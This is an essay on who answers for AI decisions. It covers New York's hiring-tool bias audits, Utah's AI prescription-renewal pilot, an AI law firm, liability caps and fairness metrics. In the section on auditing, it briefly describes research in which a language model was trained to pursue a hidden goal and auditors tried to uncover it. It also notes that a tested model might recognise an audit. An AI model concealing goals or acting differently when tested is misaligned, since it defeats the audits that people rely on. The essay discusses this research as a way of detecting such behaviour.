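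The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs it with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. His priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. In October he presented a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. More staff could improve the review of published audits, but the department will struggle to reach employers that haven't published one while each company decides for itself whether the law applies.

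Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, plans to withdraw its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department has concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group, intentionally or not) are unconstitutional. DLA Piper's *US federal* still advises employers to keep monitoring their results.

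Local Law 144 would remain in force despite these changes, because the city's rules include their own definition of the impact ratio and set no threshold. However, the rules take their race and sex categories from a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report, so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

### Who pays the auditor

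Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

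This doesn't prove that the auditor was dishonest, since a company with a failing audit could decide not to publish it. Some auditors openly criticize the city's standard. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm built software for these audits, call the law's tests a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) and list data reliability among the problems.

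Better evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

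The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a hiring tool. Still, a city could assign auditors to AI tools and collect the fees itself.

### What the auditor can see

Most employers rent their hiring tools, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually examine the model or the data behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

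An auditor can compare outcomes across groups using a spreadsheet of past decisions. If the vendor lets her submit applications, she can also test whether the tool treats the same application differently when only the applicant's identity changes. She needs the developers' help to check what they trained the tool to predict.

An experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests that an audit's success depends on how much access the auditors have. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. An auditor of a rented hiring tool has much the same access as the fourth team. However, four teams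 are too few to be conclusive, and a hidden goal is not the same as discrimination.

### When the system changes

An annual audit describes the tool as it was when the auditor tested it. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that suppliers update or replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Even an unchanged model can give different results if the applicants change or the employer raises the cut-off score.

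Employers may also lack the evidence to explain a particular decision. Piernot observes that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that applied. If the accountant complains in October about a ranking from March, the company may have her application and her rank but no way to reproduce the result. A human reviewer would not solve this, because the reviewer wouldn't know which version had produced the ranking either.

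The remedy is better records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to its effects. In the hiring case, this would mean saving the model version, settings and cut-off with every ranking, and having the vendor keep old versions available. An auditor could then run the accountant's file through the March version again, with and without the career break.

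### AI systems as auditors

AI systems can now do some of the auditing, which makes frequent tests much cheaper. In July 2025 Anthropic described AI agents it had built to investigate other models. One agent examined the model with the hidden goal from the earlier experiment and found the goal in 13% of its attempts. When a separate agent combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent wrote tests that distinguished altered models from ordinary ones 88% of the time. An agent that held many exploratory conversations at once found seven of ten planted habits.

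These agents ran on 2025 models, so agents built on newer models can probably do better. They mostly looked for odd goals and habits rather than discrimination, so their success rates may not carry over to hiring tools. The researchers had also planted the flaws themselves, but nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a real hiring tool.

AI auditors have a particular advantage in looking for discrimination because they can write thousands of realistic applications and vary the company, the job and the instructions. Karvonen and Marks used this method to find bias that simple tests had missed. An AI auditor that read only the models' stated reasons would have missed that bias too, and any AI auditor would still have to keep the model under test from recognising the audit.

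False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed cases. Suppose an AI auditor checks 1,000 hiring tools, of which 50 are seriously biased. It detects 90% of the biased tools and wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones. It will flag 45 biased tools and 95 fair ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. A more careful auditor could still use the results to decide which 140 tools to examine, but they would be too unreliable to justify fines.

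An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the model it tests. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An auditor built on the same model as the hiring tool might not flag the tool for marking down applicants with career breaks. Using models from different developers would help, though Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

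Someone has to check the AI auditor, and a regulator could do this without having a better auditor. It could keep a secret collection of hiring tools, some with biases it had planted and some it had tested thoroughly and found fair, and measure how often the AI auditor judges them correctly. It could also test human auditors on the same collection to see whether they do better. Like the fake weapons that airport scanners display to test screeners, the planted biases would test only for problems that somebody had thought of.

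### What people still have to do

Defenders of human control can reply that audits move the human work rather than remove it. People have to choose which test of fairness to use, because reasonable definitions can conflict. They also decide which groups to compare, and whether to look at everyone who scores above the median or only at those who get interviews. An audit by sex would miss a tool that rejects every applicant with a career break, unless someone had thought to check how it treats carers.

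People also have to act on the result. A company could program its hiring tool to stop automatically when the impact ratio falls below 0.8, but someone would then have to decide whether to retrain the tool, replace it, or defend the difference as the result of a real job requirement. Local Law 144 leaves this step to the employer, which is a serious weakness. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

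The reply is correct, but it doesn't support having a professional approve each decision. A statistician can design the test and a manager can suspend the tool without either reading 380 files. The recruiter's expertise is still useful for deciding whether a difference in results is justified, but she can decide that once for all applicants.

Audits should also cover the people who use the tool. An audit of the ranking alone doesn't show what recruiters do with it, so the company should calculate impact ratios for its final decisions too. New York applicants can ask for a different selection process, although employers generally don't have to provide one. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers, so an applicant who avoids an audited tool may be judged by a recruiter who has never been tested for bias.

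Handling individual complaints is the hardest part of human review to replace. The accountant wants someone to look at her own application again, and a good impact ratio doesn't give her that. Her complaint could also improve the next audit, because it might be the first sign that career breaks are the problem. But someone has to pass it on, and in New York three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

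## Can an AI system decide alone while someone else remains answerable?

An AI system can decide alone while someone else remains answerable, as long as that person or organization can explain the system's decisions, correct them and pay for any harm they cause. Banks already do this when their software blocks a card payment. This is harder to show in medicine. Utah has agreed to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, but in the results published so far, a doctor checked every renewal first.

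### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company while it tests a product. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. Federal law also restricts who can prescribe, and a state can't waive it. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

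The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. Utah's licensing division will not treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice if Doctronic follows the agreed safety rules. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore name a doctor who played no part in the decision. Patients keep their right to sue.

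The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and left out controlled substances such as opioids. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients pay a $4 fee. They prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. The software checks a pharmacy database and applies clinical guidelines. It passes unusual cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

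The agreement removes the doctor in three phases:

- **Phase one:** a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** the AI issues renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The doctor is in the loop in phase one and on the loop after that. By phase three the supervision is quite loose, because the doctor sees only one renewal in ten and cannot stop the other nine, and even that one may be reviewed after the patient already has the pills.

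### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of these and asked for more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, there were about two renewals that neither doctor considered appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. The AI sent the other 28 requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

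The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the AI because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the AI's score but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which the original plan did not include.

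Utah set a stricter test for its second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of benchmark but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's test, both with its 91% agreement rate and with the 97% it reached after second opinions.

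About three months in, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

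When a doctor checks every renewal, one would hope for a clean record anyway, so it is weak evidence about the AI alone. Phase two won't settle the matter either. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases came to harm, we could be 95% confident only that the rate of harm was below about 1 in 400, and serious harm from a routine refill is presumably much rarer than that.

Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, and all the results published by December 2026 come from that phase. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so most of the first term passed before the AI could issue a renewal by itself.

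### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot after it had started. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about whether the dose is still right, whether the treatment still works, and whether the patient has side effects or takes a new drug that interacts with the refilled one. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

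The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should take such positions in public meetings. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board unanimously ratified its letter at its public meeting on May 21. The two sides have since formed a working group.

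In its reply, the state defended the phase that should have worried the board least, when a doctor reviews everything. If those reviews are why the pilot is safe, its safety doesn't justify stopping them.

The state made a better argument two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compared the AI with how refill requests are handled today. Doctors often approve them from a queue without looking closely at the patient's recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects and interactions may well be more careful than either.

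But the memo concedes that a patient's full medical record matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. A blood pressure pill may no longer suit someone whose kidneys have got worse, and the pharmacy database doesn't hold kidney test results. The state still recommended encouraging patients to share their records instead of requiring it, because a requirement might cut off access for the roughly 22% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider.

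The memo also plays down the risk by saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet a few pages later it proposes requiring current laboratory results for several blood thinners and a diuretic on the list, and removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. According to the slides for the board, the state later removed one drug. So the board seems to have been right about some of the drugs, but this doesn't show that a doctor has to approve every refill of an allergy tablet.

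The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), accepts that cost and distance keep many patients from seeing a doctor for renewals. But doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and Mello warns that these visits may disappear. Comparing refill decisions would not show whether this had happened.

### The $200 cap

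Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and says this holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). But Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Utah preserved patients' legal remedies in its agreement with Doctronic, but under the company's terms of service, patients would give up most of them. The state's May memo found that the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that no doctor–patient relationship existed, and that they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

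A court might have refused to enforce those terms. If it had enforced them, the malpractice policy would have been nearly worthless to patients, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. In its slides for the medical board, it listed updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

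### Licensing a company or licensing a function

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah did this through a waiver that lasts a year or two, but two proposals from autumn 2026 would make such permission permanent in different ways. The physician Azra Bihorac compares them in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

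The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, published version 2.1 of a model bill for state legislatures on September 25. The bill would license a company as a new kind of health care provider, whose AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

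The AMA published its governance framework on October 13. It would authorise an AI system for one defined clinical function, on evidence that the system performs that function well, and only while it continues to do so. According to a footnote, this authorisation is "not licensure to practice medicine".

| | Cicero model bill | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | A company, as a care provider | An AI system, for a defined function |
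| How the AI qualifies | It matches a reasonably prudent human provider; a provisional licence can come first | Evidence, then continued good performance |
| Who answers for harm | The company; its medical director is not automatically liable | Developers, deployers and physicians, according to what each controls |

The Cicero bill has an advantage for injured patients. Under it, a provider–patient relationship exists when a patient relies on the service, so the company could not deny owing her a duty of care, as Doctronic did in its terms. She would know whom to sue, which the woman with the missed lung cancer might have preferred to having to choose between a radiologist, a hospital and a developer.

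The medical director's protection from liability is also more defensible than it sounds. A director who oversees a million AI decisions cannot weigh each one, and the bill rules out only liability that comes automatically with the post. Directors could presumably still be liable for their own carelessness, such as ignoring reports of a dangerous error.

The licensing process is the weak part. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so an understaffed agency could end up licensing systems that nobody had examined. A rule that materially restricts AI providers would need a two-thirds vote of a governor-appointed advisory board, and other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on the services. Companies in a sandbox would also get a cap on damages for losses such as pain and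 suffering. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year, and neither passed.

The AMA's approach fits the evidence better, because safely renewing allergy tablets doesn't show that an AI system can manage a heart rhythm drug. But the approach could be slow if every function needs its own trial. The AMA's members also compete with the systems it wants to restrict, and the Cicero bill's provisions would help AI companies.

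Legislators could both license the company, so that patients have someone to hold responsible, and authorise each clinical function separately. Aviation is regulated in a similar way: an airline needs a certificate to operate, and each type of aircraft it flies needs its own.

Utah may be moving towards something similar. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office posted on November 24. The draft separates systems that only assist, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the result, and systems that treat patients without meaningful review. The company would answer as a provider and get no protection from malpractice claims. A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached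 the patient.

In October, Utah approved three more pilots, for acne treatment, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the acne pilot, Nolla Health will have its AI write first prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

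### An AI law firm in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, which it called the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps small businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software reads the invoice, writes to the debtor and prepares the documents for the small claims court.

Named solicitors at the firm answer for everything the system produces, and the regulator can discipline them if it goes wrong. The firm must carry the same professional insurance as other law firms. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and later only samples, much like Utah's phases. The software does not propose case law, where language models are prone to invent sources, and it needs the client's approval for each step.

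The human in the loop is therefore the client rather than the solicitor. A plumber who approves a letter knows whether the customer paid, which is often the most important fact, but may not notice a legal error. The solicitor is answerable for such errors without having read every letter.

Garfield's solicitors answer for its work much as an audit partner answers for work that junior staff did. In Utah, by contrast, the doctor whose name is on a Doctronic renewal has protection from discipline. Each arrangement makes some sense, because Garfield's solicitors control the system and can change it, while a doctor who only provides a name for Doctronic's renewals may have no control over them.

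The English example is reassuring mainly because little can go wrong. The sums are small, and if the debtor disputes the claim, a judge decides it. A patient who takes the wrong drug has no comparable chance to dispute the decision.

### Replacing blame with a price

Strict liability can compensate people without finding anyone at fault. A company that must pay for every injury its system's errors cause can buy insurance and pass the cost on to its customers.

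Some countries already do this for other risks. Since 1988 the United States has taxed vaccines, at 75 cents per dose for each disease they prevent, to compensate people whom vaccines injure. Claimants don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

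A simple sum shows what this would mean for a $4 renewal. Suppose each harmful renewal does $200,000 of damage. The expected damages per renewal are the chance of harm multiplied by $200,000, so the fee covers them only if the chance is below:

$4 / $200,000 = 1 in 50,000

A cap on damages makes the sum much easier for the company:

| Most the company pays per harm | Harm rate at which damages use up the $4 fee |
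|---|---|
| $200,000 (full damages) | 1 in 50,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| $200 (the cap in Doctronic's terms for a patient who paid $4) | 1 in 50 |

The fee also goes towards identity checks and records, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), so the true limits are tighter. If only $1 were left for damages, the company could fully compensate at most one harm per 200,000 renewals.

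A liability cap leaves the harm unchanged and shifts part of the loss to patients. If 1 renewal in 20,000 causes a $200,000 injury, the expected damage is $10 per renewal. With a $50,000 cap, the company pays $2.50 of that and patients bear the other $7.50. The cap also weakens the company's incentive to improve safety. Suppose an extra check costs $2 per renewal and would halve the number of injuries. It would save the company $5 per renewal in damages without a cap but only $1.25 with one, so the company would lose money by adding the check under the cap.

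Nobody knows whether Doctronic's AI would meet the 1 in 50,000 standard. About 3% of the renewals it recommended satisfied neither reviewing doctor. If all the harm came from that 3%, damages would use up the fee unless fewer than 1 in 1,500 of these doubtful renewals caused a $200,000 injury. A rate that low is plausible, since an unnecessary month of an allergy tablet rarely hurts anyone. But to be 95% confident that the overall rate was below 1 in 50,000, the state would need about 150,000 renewals in a row without such an injury.

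Insurers have the same difficulty, because they normally set premiums from past claims and there are few involving AI systems. They also prefer independent risks, such as the different mistakes that a thousand doctors make at different times. A faulty software update could affect every patient in the same week.

Insurers' current policies on AI vary. Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, helps members with claims involving AI only if a human remains the decision maker. The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, had no exclusion for AI in October 2025, its chief operating officer told Medical Economics (2025), though some other insurers were introducing special AI cover. According to GARP, the start-up Armilla has worked with Lloyd's of London on cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. An insurer that insists on a human decision maker can keep doctors in charge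 of decisions even where the law doesn't require it.

Strict liability could also discourage a useful service, because the company pays for the harm it causes but earns nothing extra for preventing harm. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. If an AI service caused one serious injury per 20,000 renewals but prevented two, patients would be better off, yet a company that charged $4 per renewal and paid full damages would go out of business. A health insurer might pay more than $4 if the service reduced its hospital bills. That seems a better solution than capping damages, which would make injured patients subsidise the service.

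### When a human check makes things worse

Keeping a doctor in each decision also costs money. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review of a renewal costs $5, more than the whole fee. At $200,000 per injury, the review is worth paying for only if it prevents at least one injury in every 40,000 renewals.

Where the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor's review may not prevent any errors. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

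The study compared the AI with physicians, not with physicians who review the AI's answers. Whether review helps depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer corrects and how many right answers she overturns. Suppose the AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the reviewer corrects a fifth of its 200 mistakes, which is 40. She improves the results only if she overturns fewer than 40 of the 800 right answers, or 1 in 20. If the AI gets 950 right, she corrects 10 of its 50 mistakes and must overturn fewer than 10 right answers, or 1 in 95, to improve the results. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to harming as the AI gets better.

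Experiments with doctors suggest this is a real danger. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues, including Parsons and Rodman, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but mostly did not benefit.

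Similarly, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so their average accuracy did not improve even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers calculated that it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. This fits the pattern in Vaccaro's review of human–AI teams. Utah's design partly follows the same idea, with the AI handling routine renewals and sending the others to doctors.

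Human review is still worth having when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. Simulated cases contain the facts needed to reach the answer, but real patients forget things or leave them out. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, raised this problem at the May meeting. Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had collected, so they could not easily have caught an omission. The patient's own doctor, with years of test results, might have caught it. If Utah wants human review to add safety, it should send renewals that depend on a patient's history to someone who has that history, and stop paying for reviews based only on the AI's notes.

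### Reasons, apology and discipline

An insurer can compensate injured patients without giving them the other things they want. In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Besides compensation, respondents wanted an explanation, an admission of responsibility, and some assurance that the same thing would not happen to others.

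The company can give reasons if it keeps good records. Doctronic has to log every decision point and make the log available for review, which is more than many doctors record about a refill. But the same agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The state could therefore find out why the AI renewed a drug that harmed someone, but the patient might have to sue to see the explanation. Utah could easily fix this, and should do so before phase two.

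An apology has to come from somebody who is sorry, or who can at least speak for the organisation and change what it does, and a chatbot's apology does not. Hospitals have shown that an institution can apologise well. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting its errors, explaining them to patients and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. In England, the Legal Ombudsman can order a law firm to apologise as well as pay, and this would cover Garfield AI's eligible clients too.

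Professional discipline is the hardest to replace. Bihorac points out that a board can question and punish a licensed doctor, whereas a licensed company can only be fined or lose its licence. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. That is a faster remedy than most disciplinary boards have, and it would protect every patient at once. But the threat may become less believable as the service grows. If 100,000 people relied on it for their blood pressure pills, shutting it down overnight would put patients at risk.

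Utah could restore some personal accountability without going back to case-by-case approval. It could require Doctronic to name one licensed doctor who chooses the drug list, decides when the AI refers patients, reads the complaints and can stop renewals of a particular drug. That doctor would answer to the medical board for those choices, as Garfield's solicitors answer to their regulator. Under the present waiver, the doctor named on a renewal can't be disciplined for trusting the AI, and the agreement doesn't make any other licensed person answerable instead.

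## Must human experts write the rules for AI systems?

Humans should keep the final say over the rules for AI systems, but professionals have a special claim to set only some of them. The premise that only human experts can set the rules implies both that humans, rather than AI, must set them and that those humans must be professionals. AI systems already help to draft and apply rules, so the first claim is plausible only if it means that people must approve the rules and be able to change them. Whether the second claim is true depends on the rule. A radiologist can estimate how often a small lung nodule turns out to be cancer, but she can't determine from her training how many needless biopsies are acceptable to catch one cancer early.

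### One score, two false-alarm rates

Some rules look technical but depend on values. Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are at high risk of reoffending. In each of two groups, 70% of the people it flags are truly high risk, and it catches 70% of those who are. That sounds like equal treatment. But half of group A is truly high risk, compared with a fifth of group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

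| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people the score catches (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone it flags (70% of them truly high risk) | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| People who are not high risk | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

Among defendants who are not high risk, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged as high risk.

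Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that is high risk, *c* the share of those people whom the score catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who are truly high risk. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *c* × *p* × *N*. Those people are a share *v* of everyone it flags, so it must also wrongly flag *c* × *p* × *N* × (1 − *v*) / *v*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who are not high risk gives:

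false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

- Group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.7 = 30%
- Group B: 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.7 = 7.5%

If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false-alarm rates must differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes that this conflict disappears only when the groups have equal underlying rates or the tool perfectly separates high-risk people from the rest. Neither condition is common. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar conflict for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off.

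The conflict became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score that some US courts use. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so by Chouldechova's formula the score could not be equal for both groups on every measure.

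The court could require equal false-alarm rates. If the score still flagged 70% of high-risk people in group B but also flagged 30% of low-risk people, it would flag 380 people, of whom only 37% were high risk. Or the court could use a higher cut-off for group A, which would flag fewer low-risk people in that group but miss more high-risk people.

Which measure of fairness is better depends partly on what happens to the people the system flags. If they go to jail, a false alarm takes away someone's freedom, which is a good reason to care about equal false-alarm rates. If they get extra help from a nurse, a false alarm wastes the nurse's time, while a missed patient may end up in hospital, so catching the same share of the patients who need help in each group seems more important. A statistician can count the people each kind of error affects, but can't determine from statistics alone which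 error is worse.

Philosophers also disagree about how to measure fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-alarm rates. One reason for doubt is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If 800 obviously harmless people joined group B and the score flagged none of them, group B's false-alarm rate would halve to 3.75%, even though the score would still flag the same people as before. But an innocent person in group A could reasonably reply that her group still bears far more of the mistakes.

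*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves the conflict by requiring accurate risk scores for both groups, but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. By Chouldechova's formula, though, flagged people in the two groups would still have different chances of the predicted outcome, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that choosing to measure a gap as a ratio or as a difference can change whether anyone detects discrimination. A tool that selects 2% of men and 1% of women has a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5. One that selects 90% of men and 80% of women has a gap of ten points and a ratio of 0.89. The four-fifths rule would flag only the first tool, and a limit of five percentage points would flag only the second.

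Engineers may make these choices without noticing. Ali Etemad, a computer engineer interviewed in Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, found that different training methods could make the same model more or less biased, even on the same data. He adds that a developer can equalise results by making them worse for the group that does best, which hardly anyone wants.

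### What professionals know

In its response to the US government's AI Action Plan, the AMA called clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for a given use, fits the standard of care and supports the doctor-patient relationship. Under the standing policy in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), specialty societies, clinical experts and specialists in health data should set the standards for AI in their own fields. Utah's medical board made a similar claim when it asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

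Professionals know things that developers miss. A nurse in a poor neighbourhood could have warned the designers of the biased health program that some very sick patients cost little because they rarely see a doctor. Professionals also have a duty to their clients, whereas a developer's managers answer mainly to its owners. Sharma (2023) argues in *Setting a Higher Bar* that professionals can also revise their guidance faster than a legislature can pass a law.

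Human experts already write rules that software could follow. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, published guidelines in 2017 on small lung nodules that show up by chance on scans. For a low-risk patient with a single solid nodule under 6 millimetres, the society recommends no routine follow-up. A developer could build that rule into a tool that reads every scan.

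But the guideline also rests on a judgment that a chance of cancer below about 1% is too small to justify routine scans. Radiologists are the right people to estimate the risk, but patients and whoever pays for the scans should also have a say in whether to accept it. "Uniquely" is too strong even for the technical part, because testing whether a tool works also takes statisticians, and patients are best placed to say whether the tool has damaged their relationship with their doctor.

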